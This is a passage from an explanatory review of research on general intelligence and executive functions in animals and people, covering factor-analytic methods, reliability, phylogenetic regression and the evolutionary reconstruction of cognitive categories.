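Only the spatial group appears in all three. Hopkins and colleagues also reported a g factor in their chimpanzees, while the reanalysis had found none in either chimpanzees or children. It would be surprising if two samples of the same species had differently organised minds, and there are more ordinary explanations for the different results.

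The two studies used different tasks. Hopkins and colleagues included tool use, which the reanalysis had left out, and this made it easier for a group of tool tasks to emerge. They left out a task on adding quantities, which had been part of the mixed group in the reanalysis. Many tasks also didn't distinguish well between individuals, because Herrmann and colleagues had designed the battery to compare species.

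The statistical methods differed too. Hopkins and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance and doesn't require the analyst to specify a structure in advance. The analyst can then "rotate" the result, which redistributes the loadings among the components without changing the correlations they reproduce. Suppose two spatial and two social tasks all load .7 on a general component, and the spatial tasks load .4 and the social tasks −.4 on a second one. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings on the first component plus the product of their loadings on the second. Two tasks of the same kind correlate at .49 + .16 = .65, and two of different kinds at .49 − .16 = .33. After rotation, the spatial tasks load .78 on one component and .21 on the other, and these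 loadings are reversed for the social tasks. The correlations are still .65 and .33.

The unrotated solution looks like general intelligence and the rotated one like two separate abilities, but both describe the same data equally well. Hopkins and colleagues found g without rotation and three groups of tasks with it. Part of the disagreement about chimpanzees is therefore about how to present the correlations, and testing more chimpanzees would not settle that part.

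Hopkins and colleagues also retested 86 of their chimpanzees two years later. Individual differences were stable, although the animals improved somewhat on spatial and numerical tasks. The researchers estimated the heritability of the general score at about .53. So the battery measures something lasting about a chimpanzee, but that could be temperament, such as how willing the animal is to work with people. Later researchers have sometimes treated the structure as settled. For example, *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* reduces each animal's results on the 13 tasks to one average, but an average can be calculated whether or not the tasks measure the same thing.

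### The case for general intelligence in animals

Burkart and colleagues argue that the evidence as a whole supports the existence of general intelligence in mammals. Their best evidence comes from mice, where g usually explains 30% to 40% of the variance in batteries of learning tasks. Mice with a high g also have better working memory and selective attention, and do better on tests of reasoning, such as working out by exclusion what an unfamiliar item means.

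Differences in g among mice don't seem to be simply differences in how frightened they are in a laboratory. In a study of 43 mice, g was unrelated to direct measures of fear, to the senses or to physical fitness, but mice with a higher g explored more. Two experiments suggest that exploring doesn't itself make a mouse score better. Drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more without improving their performance, and exposing young mice to many new environments had the same result. These experiments are much better evidence than another correlation would have been. But they don't show that g in mice is the same thing as g in people. The mouse batteries consist largely of basic learning tasks, and *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the possibility that associative learning matters more for animals' scores, while people tend to solve such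 tasks by finding rules.

There is less evidence from primates. A first component explained 48% of the variance in 30 rhesus macaques. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, but in a sample of only 22.

Burkart and colleagues therefore also compare species, and write G for a general factor in species' scores. One analysis counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. A single factor explained 65% of the variance and correlated with brain size. Burkart and colleagues argue that if each species had its own set of skills specialised for its own problems, there would be no reason for the same species to score higher on every measure.

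Scott-Phillips and Barton (2017) reply that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, from which one can't infer how minds work or how they evolved. For example, a population of identical chimpanzees might all be brilliant at every task, but their scores would not vary, so there would be no g. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* likewise treats g as a feature of the sample, not a measure of how general any individual is.

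Another reply to Burkart and colleagues proposes a different cause for the correlations between abilities. Individuals differ in how many harmful mutations they carry, and mutations that disturb early development could impair many separate abilities at once. Specialised skills would then correlate even if they shared no reasoning process. This would also explain why intelligence in people correlates with health and height. In a third reply, Buskell and Halina object that "general intelligence" covers several things that need not occur together. They cite grackles and New Caledonian crows, in which behavioural flexibility seems to vary independently of problem-solving and brain size.

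Both objections seem correct but limited. But the mutation hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the results from mice, because it gives no particular reason to expect g to be more closely related to attention than to physical condition.

The correlations in animals may also be weaker than reports of general factors suggest. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between cognitive measures, which averaged .185, with a 95% interval from .087 to .287. That is less than half the average among the Scottish tests. They conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak, and warn that misapplied factor analysis can give spurious results.

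It may seem puzzling that g can explain 30% to 40% of the variance in mice and a similar share in people if animals' correlations are so much lower. The explanation is that a first component always explains something. When k tests all correlate at r, its share of the variance is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If five tests correlate at .185, the first factor explains 35% of the variance. It would explain 20% even if the tests were unrelated, and chance correlations raise that figure in small samples. The share of variance is therefore a poor way to compare mice with people, especially if the batteries differ in length. The same problem affects studies of birds. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* describes three earlier studies in which 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below .25. It says that researchers keep proposing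 single factors despite results like these, which usually come from fewer than 20 animals.

The evidence for g in animals could look weak because the tasks are noisy. If the tasks had reliabilities of .50, an observed correlation of .185 would rise to .37 after correction for unreliability, close to the uncorrected human figure. Researchers can't rely on this explanation until they know how reliable the tasks are.

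### Correlations across species and within them

G can exist without g, much as the cylinder and A-not-B tests correlated across species but not among individual animals. In the following invented example, four animals from each of three species take a memory test and a tool test:

| Species | Scores of the four animals (memory, tools) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
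| B | (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4), (6, 6) | (5, 5) |
| C | (7, 7), (7, 9), (9, 7), (9, 9) | (8, 8) |

Within species A, an animal that scores 3 on memory is as likely to score 1 as 3 on tools, so the correlation is zero. The correlation is also zero in B and C, but the species averages correlate perfectly. Someone who ignored species and analysed all twelve animals together would find a correlation of .86 and might conclude that animals with good memories are good with tools.

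Species C might simply have a larger brain, or be calmer around people. Völter and colleagues conclude that correlations between species can't show that a test measures an ability of individuals. Burkart and colleagues accept this, and say researchers have to validate g and G separately.

They also suspect, plausibly, that primate studies that find G without g usually do so because they test too few animals. Amici and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, found neither g nor G with 17 tasks and seven primate species. They tested 99 animals, but only 5 to 27 of each species, which is very few for finding a correlation within a species. For G, they had only seven species to compare, including four great apes that may hardly differ in general intelligence. Their result is therefore weak evidence against either factor.

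### Species that share their ancestors

Related species do not provide independent evidence, as the example of the monkeys and parrots showed. Suppose four species, A to D, have the brain sizes and problem-solving scores below. A and B shared a lineage for 90% of the time since the common ancestor of all four, and so did C and D.

| Species | Brain size | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
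| B | 12 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

In an ordinary regression, problem-solving rises by 0.68 points for each unit of brain size, and the correlation is .92. But within each pair, A and B or C and D, the one with the larger brain (B or C) has the lower score. The whole positive relation comes from the difference between the two pairs, which may have arisen only once, for reasons unrelated to brain size.

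The ordinary regression misses this because it treats the four species as unrelated:

score = a + b × brain size + error

It assumes that the errors of different species are uncorrelated. Phylogenetic regression instead assumes, in its simplest form, that they correlate in proportion to shared history, which here means .9 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The slope b is the same as one would get by replacing the four species with three independent comparisons. Differences build up over time, so a difference between two species counts for more if they separated recently. For each comparison, one divides by the time during which the two sides evolved apart, adding up both sides:

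| Comparison | Brain difference | Score difference | Time apart | Brain × score ÷ time | Brain² ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −10 | 20 |
| C minus D | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | −10 | 20 |
| First pair minus second | 8 | 6 | 1.9 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

(The time for the last row is 0.9 plus 0.05 on each side, with the 0.05 added because the average of two living species only estimates their ancestor's value.) The slope is the sum of the fifth column divided by the sum of the sixth, or 5.3 ÷ 73.7 = 0.07, down from the original 0.68.

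Real relationships can survive correction for shared ancestry. Burkart and colleagues used phylogenetic regression to compare G with a measure of self-control from a separate data set. In the 11 species with both measures, one still explained about 66% of the variance in the other. Shared ancestry is therefore unlikely to explain the relationship, though 11 species is a small sample. The correction also doesn't address whether some species are better suited to being tested. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, think that failures to account for such circumstances can explain any apparent difference in kind between the minds of nonhuman vertebrates. In their view, species differ mainly in how much researchers have to allow for these circumstances.

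### What schooling and training change

Schooling is the largest intervention on human intelligence, and it seems to raise IQ. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway increased compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study of more than 100,000 Norwegian men that used this reform to estimate that a year of school adds 3.7 IQ points. But an IQ score combines results from many tests, so it could rise because g rises or because pupils get better at some of the tests.

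These two possibilities imply different patterns of gains. If schooling raises g, it should improve each test in proportion to its loading, so a test with a loading of .8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of .4. Ritchie and colleagues checked this with the 1,091 Scots, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11, before they differed much in how long they had been at school. They compared three models, all of which accounted for the childhood score. In the first, schooling affected the ten later tests only through g. In the second, it also affected two of them directly. In the third, it affected tests directly and had no effect on g.

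The last model did best. It required direct effects of education on seven tests. The largest was on recalling a story, and there were none on repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, or remembering a sequence of locations. This fits Spearman's 1927 conjecture that education mostly affects specific abilities.

All three models fitted the data well and differed little, with values of .961, .963 and .966 on an index where 1 is perfect. The third did best on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra paths, by 19 points over the g-only model and 10 over the mixed one. People also chose how long to stay at school, and one test at 11 can't measure everything that influenced the choice. Nearly sixty years passed between the tests, so schooling might have raised g in young adults and the effect then faded. It is also unclear which skills benefit most. *Education Does Not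 Affect Cognitive Decline in Aging* reports that education is more strongly associated with factual knowledge than with memory for events, whereas story recall gained most among the Scots.

If the result holds, it is a problem for mutualism, which predicts that gains in one ability will spread to others. A defender could reply that abilities strengthen each other mainly in early childhood, before these Scots took their first test. The result is consistent with a common cause that schooling doesn't affect. It is also consistent with Kovacs and Conway's theory if lessons mostly improve specialised processes.

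Their theory also predicts that training executive processes should improve scores on many tests at once. Burkart and colleagues describe an experiment with 29 mice in which working-memory training raised g, largely by improving selective attention. The effect was smaller when the training demanded less attention. Similar claims about people are much disputed. The critics who proposed the mutation hypothesis cite a 2014 review, which concluded that existing training studies could not establish a gain in the underlying abilities rather than in scores on particular tests.

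## Executive functions in adults, children and chimpanzees

Kovacs and Conway's theory depends on a pool of executive processes that many tests draw on. These processes, usually called executive functions, keep thought and behaviour directed at a goal. Psychologists disagree about how many there are. Some patients with brain damage fail a card-sorting test of executive function but can do the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on pegs. Others show the opposite pattern, so there may be more than one function. But *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues, 2018) mentions a review that counted 68 supposed executive functions in the literature, which is surely too many.

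### Three functions in 137 students

The most influential decomposition has three functions. Inhibition is deliberately holding back an automatic response, shifting is switching between tasks or rules, and updating is replacing old information in working memory with new. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, tested it by giving 137 students at the University of Colorado three tasks for each function:

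| Function | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting | alternate between adding and subtracting 3; between judging a number and a letter; between a large figure and the small figures that form it | extra time for switching |
| Updating | remember the latest word in each of several categories; remember the last four letters of a list; keep count of high, medium and low tones | accuracy |
| Inhibition | avoid looking at a flash; withhold a response after a tone; name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour (the Stroop task) | accuracy for the first two, extra time for the Stroop task |

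Every such task also requires abilities unrelated to control, such as seeing colours or doing sums. Miyake and colleagues therefore compared factors, each representing what the three tasks for one function had in common. They estimated a correlation of .63 between the inhibition and updating factors. If every task had a loading of .5 on its own factor, two inhibition tasks would correlate at .5 × .5 = .25, and an inhibition task and an updating task at .5 × .63 × .5 = .16. The case for separate functions therefore depends on rather small differences between correlations. With 137 people, the standard error of a single correlation is about .08, nearly as large as the .09 difference in this example.

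In the study that made the three executive functions famous, a model with three correlated factors fitted best. Its chi-square, a measure of misfit, was 20.3, compared with 36.2 for a single factor. Inhibition was barely distinguishable from updating. Merging only these two factors raised the chi-square to 24.3, an increase of 4.0, where 3.84 is the threshold for statistical significance, and the 95% interval for their correlation ran from .30 to .96.

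The scoring may also have helped to create the factors. All three shifting scores were differences in time and all three updating scores were proportions correct, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard shifting and updating each had largely a single method, while inhibition had a mixture. But this can't be the whole explanation, because shifting also predicted a count of errors on the card-sorting test (with a coefficient of .38). In that test, people have to notice that the sorting rule has changed, and the score is the number of times they stick to the old rule. Inhibition added almost nothing to this prediction, but it did predict the number of moves people needed for the Tower of Hanoi (.37), which often requires moving a disk away from where it has to end up.

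### How inhibition lost its factor

In later work, Friedman, Miyake and their colleagues replaced the three factors with a common factor that affects all nine tasks, plus one factor specific to updating and one specific to shifting. Inhibition no longer has a factor of its own. In an invented example, every task loads .5 on the common factor, and the updating tasks also load .4 on the updating factor. Two updating tasks then correlate at .25 + .16 = .41, while an inhibition task correlates at .25 with either an updating task or another inhibition task. Because the inhibition tasks have no more in common with one another than with the other tasks, a separate inhibition factor would not explain any additional correlation.

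People may still inhibit responses. Miyake and Friedman (2012), in *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*, interpret the common factor as the ability to maintain goals. Someone who keeps the goal of naming the ink color firmly in mind may not need a separate process to suppress the word. In a 2000 footnote, Miyake and colleagues had already noted that inhibition might consist of boosting the weaker response instead of suppressing the stronger one, and that their results fitted either account.

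Researchers also disagree about what the common factor measures. According to *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information*, it reflects how fast people take in information. If that is right, the students who did well on many of the tasks were quick but not necessarily good at controlling themselves.

### How often the models replicate

Karr and colleagues collected 46 samples with 9,756 participants in which researchers had fitted factor models to executive tasks. The accepted models had one to five factors. Nearly all fitted excellently, although the studies' statistical power averaged only .44. Karr and colleagues suspect that journals favour models that fit well, even if those models would not fit a new sample.

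Karr and colleagues tested how often seven models would be acceptable if the studies were repeated many times. They generated 5,000 artificial samples from the correlations in each of 21 real samples, then fitted every model to each artificial sample. A model was acceptable if the estimation reached a proper solution that fitted reasonably well. For adults, the revised model with a common factor did best, but it was acceptable in only 41% or 42% of artificial samples, depending on the measure of fit. The original three-factor model was acceptable in 25% or 32%. Under strict criteria, the figures for the revised model fell to 17% or 13%.

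The revised model is the best of several weak models, and some of the evidence for it is not independent because Friedman and colleagues reanalysed the same data in several papers. Rosales, Wong and Looney also doubt the three-factor model in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions* (2023). They prefer a network model, in which tasks are connected directly instead of through underlying factors.

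### Does control differentiate in childhood?

In the review by Karr and colleagues, researchers accepted a one-factor model for five of the nine preschool samples and a two-factor model for the other four. None of these models had a separate shifting factor. Among schoolchildren, researchers most often accepted a three-factor model (7 of 15 samples), and they never accepted a one-factor model for adolescents or adults. Many developmental psychologists conclude that a general capacity for control divides into several as children grow. One proposed mechanism is that areas of the cortex have no fixed function early in life and become specialised through use.

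Changes in measurement alone could produce the same results. Critics point out that researchers have rarely tested shifting in preschoolers, and a factor analysis can't find an ability that no task measures. The tasks for inhibition also differ with age. The colour-word task depends on automatic reading, so young children often get a version in which they say "night" to a picture of the sun. Even among seven studies of children and adolescents that used the colour-word version, Karr and colleagues found six different ways of scoring it.

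The apparent simplicity of children's abilities may also be partly a statistical artefact. In the artificial samples based on children and adolescents (without the preschoolers), the one-factor model was acceptable most often, in 32% to 36% of cases. It led because it could be estimated 97% of the time, compared with only 36% for the three-factor model. When estimation succeeded, the one-factor model met the fit criteria less often than any other model.

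Comparing how strongly the functions correlate at different ages is more informative than counting accepted factors. Bandettini, Giofrè and colleagues (2025) combined factor analyses of toddlers and preschoolers and found a correlation of .66 between working memory and inhibition, almost the same as the .63 between updating and inhibition in the Colorado students. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but it gives no sign that these two functions become less correlated between the ages of 4 and 20. Shifting may still separate from the others. To show this, researchers would have to test the same children at different ages, using tasks that satisfy measurement invariance across those ages, and find that shifting's correlations with the other functions fall.

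### Nine tasks for children and chimpanzees

Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022), in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, built a battery that avoids some of these problems. It has three tasks for each function, including shifting, and none of the tasks requires language. They tested 55 chimpanzees in sanctuaries in Kenya and Uganda and 190 Scottish children aged 3 to 6, 185 of whom contributed to the main analysis.

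In the inhibition tasks, children and chimpanzees could see a reward in a transparent container that couldn't be opened, and had to choose an opaque container instead. One version used a pair of boxes, another used 24 cylinders on the floor, and the third used a grid of doors. In the memory tasks, they had to remember where a reward was, or which boxes they had already searched, while a second task interfered. In two of the shifting tasks, they had to attend to one feature, such as the material filling a tray, and ignore another, such as the boxes or cups. In the third, the correct box depended on which of two shelves the experimenter presented.

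Völter and colleagues first checked whether each task provoked the errors it was meant to provoke, and then looked at correlations. An inhibition task, for example, can't measure inhibition if no participant is tempted to respond incorrectly.

| Check | Children | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition, three tasks: first choice was the visible reward | 82% to 94% | 65% to 85% |
| Shifting, shelves: errors that were correct for the other shelf | 76% | 69% |
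| Shifting, boxes: correct before and after a distracting feature was added | 74%, 56% | 63%, 70% |
| Memory, boxes: correct without and with interference | 85%, 56% | 60%, 38% |
| Memory, grid: closeness to the right place without and with interference | 94%, 77% | 63%, 65% |
| Memory, updating: correct without and with interference | 88%, 74% | 59%, 51% |

For the remaining shifting task, the check used a separate group of 43 children. The children passed every check, but the chimpanzees' results were less clear. Interference did not impair their performance in the grid task. Neither did the distracting feature in the boxes task, perhaps because their attention was already fixed on the relevant feature. In the updating task, they did no better than chance without interference and worse than chance with it. Their scores on this task had high retest reliability, so it measures something stable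 about them, but it's not obvious that this is memory.

Correlations between tasks were low to moderate in both species, and tasks for the same function did not correlate more strongly than tasks for different functions. For each of the three functions, in both species, a shared factor described the three tasks no better than treating them as unrelated. This weakens the case for the decomposition, because there is little point in asking how the functions relate if the tasks within each function do not converge.

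Völter and colleagues compared models of the whole battery. For the children, models with one factor, three correlated factors, and one of the two-factor structures all did better than a model that treated the nine tasks as unrelated, but none reliably beat the others. An exploratory analysis of the 95 children who had completed every task suggested one factor. It explained 16% of the variance, which implies a typical loading of .4 and correlations between tasks of about .16. For the chimpanzees, no model beat the one with nine unrelated tasks. An exploratory analysis of six tasks in 48 animals put shifting and memory on one factor and inhibition on another, but one-factor and two-factor models fitted about equally well.

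A sample of 55 chimpanzees is large enough to detect a strong preference. In the inhibition task with two boxes, 45 of the 53 chimpanzees tested chose the transparent box first, compared with about half expected by chance, so it clearly tempted them. Estimating correlations precisely takes far more animals. An observed correlation of zero in 55 animals has a 95% interval from about −.27 to .27. If both tasks have reliabilities of .50, correcting for unreliability turns .27 into .54, so even uncorrelated scores would be compatible with a substantial relation between the abilities. If the true correlation between two scores is .16, a sample of 55 will detect it only about one time in five. The study can therefore provide evidence against very strong relations between reliable scores, but it can't show whether there are one, two or three factors.

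The variety of the tasks may also explain why no structure emerged. Adult batteries tend to use similar computer tasks that share demands on reading and arithmetic, and Völter and colleagues suggest that this similarity may help separate factors to appear. They deliberately made their tasks for each function unlike one another, so performance may have depended mostly on the peculiarities of each task. Some children, for instance, simply lifted the cylinders from left to right. Völter and colleagues also consider that executive functions may be skills that depend on what a person or animal knows and wants in a given situation, rather than fixed abilities.

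### Self-control across species

Researchers were comparing species on inhibition before anyone had tested whether it is one ability in animals. The largest such comparison, *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean and colleagues, 2014), is the source of the cylinder and A-not-B results from 36 species, and it tested 567 animals. Species with larger brains did better, as did primate species with more varied diets. Species' scores on the two tasks were still correlated after correcting for shared ancestry. Amici and colleagues gave five inhibition tasks to six primate species, and those living in groups that often split and merge did better.

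Both studies treat inhibitory control as a single ability on which evolution can act. In a 2018 review, Völter and colleagues reanalysed data from 192 animals from 15 of MacLean's species and found no correlation between individual animals' performance on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks. When they excluded two species in which almost every animal passed A-not-B, the animals that passed did about 18% worse on the cylinder task than those that failed, although this could easily be chance.

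The single A-not-B trial could be too unreliable to reveal a real correlation with the cylinder task. For example, if its reliability is only .10, the reliability of the ten cylinder trials is .60, and the underlying abilities correlate at .50, the scores would correlate at .50 × √(.10 × .60) = .12. A study of 192 animals would fail to detect a correlation that small more than half the time. Better evidence comes from a study of 81 pheasants, which found no correlation between two very similar detour tasks, both involving transparent barriers. That sample is nearly large enough to detect a correlation of .3 with the usual 80% power.

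Völter and colleagues also reanalysed four of Amici's tasks in three species, with 5 to 19 animals per comparison. In one task, delay of gratification, an animal has to wait for a better reward. Five of the nine correlations between this task and the others were negative. The other three tasks all involved suppressing an immediate tendency, and eight of the nine correlations among them were positive. Only two of these were significant, but if the tasks were unrelated, eight or more of the nine correlations would be positive only about 2% of the time.

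People show a hint of the same division. In Duckworth and Kern's meta-analysis, executive tasks correlated .15 with one another and delay tasks correlated .21 with one another, while the correlation between the two kinds was .11 and not significant. Waiting for a reward depends partly on how much less a person values later rewards, which has little to do with stopping a response. The case for separating delay of gratification from inhibition is therefore fairly good, though the data support it more weakly than theory does.

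Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the Structure of Self-Regulation through Data-Driven Ontology Discovery*, gave adults a large battery of self-regulation tasks and questionnaires, and again found little relation between the two. Questionnaires modestly predicted real-life outcomes, while tasks mostly did not. However, participants reported these outcomes themselves, which gives questionnaires an advantage. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation lacks coherence as a construct.

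### Several abilities or unreliable tests

Weak correlations between inhibition tasks could mean that inhibition is not one ability, or that the tests are too noisy to show that it is. The second explanation is plausible because a task can produce a dependable effect and still rank individuals poorly. In the Stroop task, almost everyone is slower to name a word's ink colour when the word spells a different colour, which is why the task is popular with experimenters. But if everyone slows down by a similar amount, most of the measured differences between people will be noise.

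Subtracting one score from another often makes this worse. If two scores vary equally and are equally reliable, then

reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

Suppose people's naming times for matching and mismatching words each have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .80. The difference between the two times then has a reliability of only (.90 − .80) ÷ (1 − .80) = .50, because subtraction removes much of the stable variation between people but keeps the noise from both scores.

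But noise doesn't explain the Colorado students' results well. The inhibition tasks had reliabilities of .72, .77 and .92, compared with only .31, .42 and .63 for the updating tasks. If unreliability were the problem, updating should have lost its factor and inhibition should have kept one. No two of the nine tasks correlated above .34. Even if the two least reliable inhibition tasks had correlated that highly, correcting for noise would have raised the correlation only to .46. The students did all three inhibition tasks in one session, so day-to-day changes can't have weakened the correlations either. For adults, then, it seems more likely that these tasks draw on a general executive ability and task-specific skills than that noise is hiding a separate ability to inhibit.

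The question is open for animals. The chimpanzees' scores on inhibition tasks correlated only moderately from one session to the next. Mood and motivation add noise, although careful testing can reduce it. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) describes marmosets that became agitated during a test of whether they could keep track of hidden objects. They completed fewer trials, but agitation did not affect their scores as long as the experimenters ended a session when an animal stayed upset.

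To decide between the two explanations in animals, researchers would need at least two inhibition tasks known to be highly reliable, a second trait for comparison, and a few hundred animals of one species. Völter and colleagues picked four of their nine tasks as the most promising for future work. Only one of the four, the search among cylinders, measures inhibition.

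## Rebuilding cognitive categories from evolutionary history

Inhibition, shifting and working memory are categories from research on people. Psychologists who test chimpanzees or dogs for them start with the human category and check whether the animals' scores fit. Some researchers want to derive the categories from how brains evolved instead. They doubt even the broadest textbook division of the mind, into perception, cognition and action.

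In the textbook picture, an animal perceives what is around it, works out what to do, and then acts. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) traces this picture to Plato and Descartes, who thought the mind was not physical. A nonphysical mind needs one channel for perceiving the world and another for moving the body. Scientists have since replaced the nonphysical mind with computation in the brain, but they still place that computation between the same two channels.

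The history is weak evidence against the division, because a division can have a bad origin and still be right. Cisek's better argument is that neuroscientists have had trouble finding the textbook categories in the brain. Activity related to working memory or decision making appears throughout the brain, while activity related to attention and intention, which textbooks place on opposite sides of cognition, often appears together in one region and sometimes in one cell.

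### How phylogenetic refinement works

Cisek calls his alternative phylogenetic refinement. It has roughly four steps:

1. Describe a simple control system that a distant ancestor probably had.
2. Follow a single lineage forward from that ancestor, using living relatives, gene expression and embryos to work out what changed and in what order.
3. Treat every new mechanism as a modification of an older one.
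4. Put two functions in separate categories only if there is a plausible history of how they separated.

The method relies on evolution being conservative. Natural selection can only work on changes in how an existing body develops, and a change early in development usually ruins something later. Biologists can therefore often reconstruct how a lineage changed, even if they can't tell why.

Cisek starts with hunger in animals that lived more than 750 million years ago. When such an animal was short of nutrients, it moved about, which tended to bring it to richer water, where it stopped. This is a negative feedback loop, like a thermostat, because the action removes the condition that set it off. The system later acquired two modes, feeding on the spot if food was nearby and travelling further if it wasn't. Cisek acknowledges that this scenario is hypothetical, but dopamine still governs the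 switch between searching nearby and moving on in animals as different as flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates.

### From escape to choice

Choosing between actions is one of Cisek's more detailed examples. The common ancestor of vertebrates and their nearest relatives was a worm-like animal with a single patch of light-sensitive cells at the front. When a shadow fell on the patch, the cells fired and the animal swam away.

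In a later ancestor, the patch had split in two, one half on each side of the head. Each half sent signals mainly to the opposite side of the tectum, a region of the midbrain, and each side of the tectum sent its output to the same side of the body. A shadow on the left activated the right tectum, so the animal turned right, away from the shadow, and swam off. In early vertebrates, this escape circuit had given rise to an approach circuit. Part of the tectum had acquired outputs that crossed to the other side of the body, so activity there turned the animal towards an object.

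The best evidence for this stage comes from lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 520 million years ago. Electrically stimulating some sites in a lamprey's tectum makes it bend and swim away, while stimulating the front part makes it turn its eyes and head towards something and swim there. Rodents have the same two circuits. Stimulating the middle of their tectum, which receives signals from above the animal, produces defensive behaviour, while stimulating the sides, which receive signals from below, produces approach. This fits the fact that predators often come from above and food is usually on the ground. These results are close to a double dissociation, but they come from stimulating the brain rather than damaging it.

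An animal with circuits for both approach and escape has to choose between them, and a lamprey's tectum does this without a separate decision stage. A small object excites the approach cells, which have a low threshold, while a large object that is getting closer also excites the escape cells, which have a high threshold.

Choosing among several targets is a different problem. Suppose one predator is 30° to the left of straight ahead and another is 30° to the right. The average of the two escape directions is straight back, which works well. But if the two objects are pieces of food, the average direction is straight ahead, and the animal swims between them and misses both. For approach, one response has to suppress the other completely. Cells can do this through lateral inhibition, in which each cell reduces the activity of its neighbours:

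activity of A = input to A − 0.9 × activity of B

activity of B = input to B − 0.9 × activity of A

If the inputs are 10 and 8, and activity cannot fall below zero, A ends at 10 and B at 0. With a weaker inhibition of 0.5, they end at 8 and 4, and B still pulls the animal off course. These are the equations of mutualism with a minus sign, and they amplify a small difference between the inputs. The numbers are invented, but lampreys have lateral inhibition in the tectum.

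Mammals kept these circuits and added others. In Cisek's account, what textbooks call decision making is spread over at least five places:

| Choice | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Sleep or wake, feed or rest | hypothalamus |
| Approach or avoid, and which target to approach | tectum |
| Stay and feed or search further away | older parts of the forebrain |
| Reach or walk | probably the basal ganglia, below the cortex |
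| Which of several fruits to reach for | the part of the cortex that controls reaching |

In Cisek's account, the textbook boundary between perceiving and acting disappears. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, represents the object an animal is attending to or the movement it intends to make. If attention comes before cognition and intention comes after it, they have to choose. But if the region weighs up possible targets for action, its activity should reflect both where an object is and how much the animal wants it, so they don't have to choose. Cisek concludes that the brain has no decision-making system and that attention is not a biological category.

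The first conclusion seems right, at least if it means that there is no single mechanism to find. The second goes further than the evidence. Attention might consist of several mechanisms and still be a good construct, provided that tests of it correlate with each other and predict something. In the research on mice, for example, selective attention was related to g, and finding this did not require knowing how many circuits produced attention. Cisek also says very little about human thought in his reconstruction. He allows that people's brains may have acquired something like the textbook system on top of the older architecture, though he doubts that such a large redesign could have happened in a few million years.

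### Can cognition be separated from sensing and moving?

Barton and Barrett apply a similar criticism to comparative psychology as a whole. They say most researchers in the field think of cognition as manipulating internal representations, and treat eyes, hands and wings as equipment for input and output. On this view, researchers can control for differences in equipment and compare the cognition of any two species. But the categories they compare, such as planning, reasoning and executive control, come from research on people, and partly from attempts to reproduce human intelligence in computers. Crows have been described as "feathered apes", for example, without anyone asking whether apes resemble crows.

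Their main evidence that cognition can't be separated in this way comes from visual cortex. The primary visual area, where visual signals first reach the cortex, takes up a smaller share of the cortex in primates with larger brains. Many accounts of primate intelligence therefore leave vision out and attribute thinking to the rest of the cortex. According to a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues that Barton and Barrett cite, a macaque's primary visual area is 51% the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% the size. Brain imaging links these later areas to spatial attention, working memory, processing numbers and guiding movement by sight. Across primates, supposedly non-visual cortex has also expanded most in species with more visual input. Much of the growth that researchers attributed to cognition may therefore be growth in vision.

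This is good evidence against dividing the cortex into a visual part and a thinking part. It is weaker evidence against distinguishing the abilities, because one region can contribute to two abilities that otherwise differ. People born blind learn to count, so handling numbers does not depend on seeing, even if both use some of the same cortex.

Barton and Barrett also describe experiments on the A-not-B test in human infants. A baby who fails can pass if someone attaches weights to its arms during part of the test, or stands it up instead of sitting it down. Neither change should matter if the test measures only whether the baby has a concept of a lasting object. A psychologist who believes in the concept could reply that this test, like most, measures more than one thing, and that the weights affect only the reaching. Researchers could check this by comparing several tests of the concept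 that require different movements. If the results agree after accounting for reliability, the tests have something to measure apart from the movements. If they don't, Barton and Barrett are probably right, and controlling for the body removes what the researchers wanted to study.

### What shared ancestry and separate evolution permit

Biologists call traits homologous if two species inherited them from a common ancestor. A bat's wing, a human arm and a whale's flipper are homologous forelimbs. Traits are convergent if they evolved separately and came to resemble each other, like the wings of bats and butterflies. The use of homology in psychology goes back at least to Darwin. *Psychological Categories as Homologies* recounts his suggestion that people and other animals inherited fear, courage and shame from common ancestors.

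Homology justifies guesses about mechanism. If people and lampreys inherited the tectum from the same ancestor, experiments on lampreys can suggest how ours works. But homology doesn't guarantee a shared capability, since some animals use their homologous forelimbs to fly and others use them to swim.

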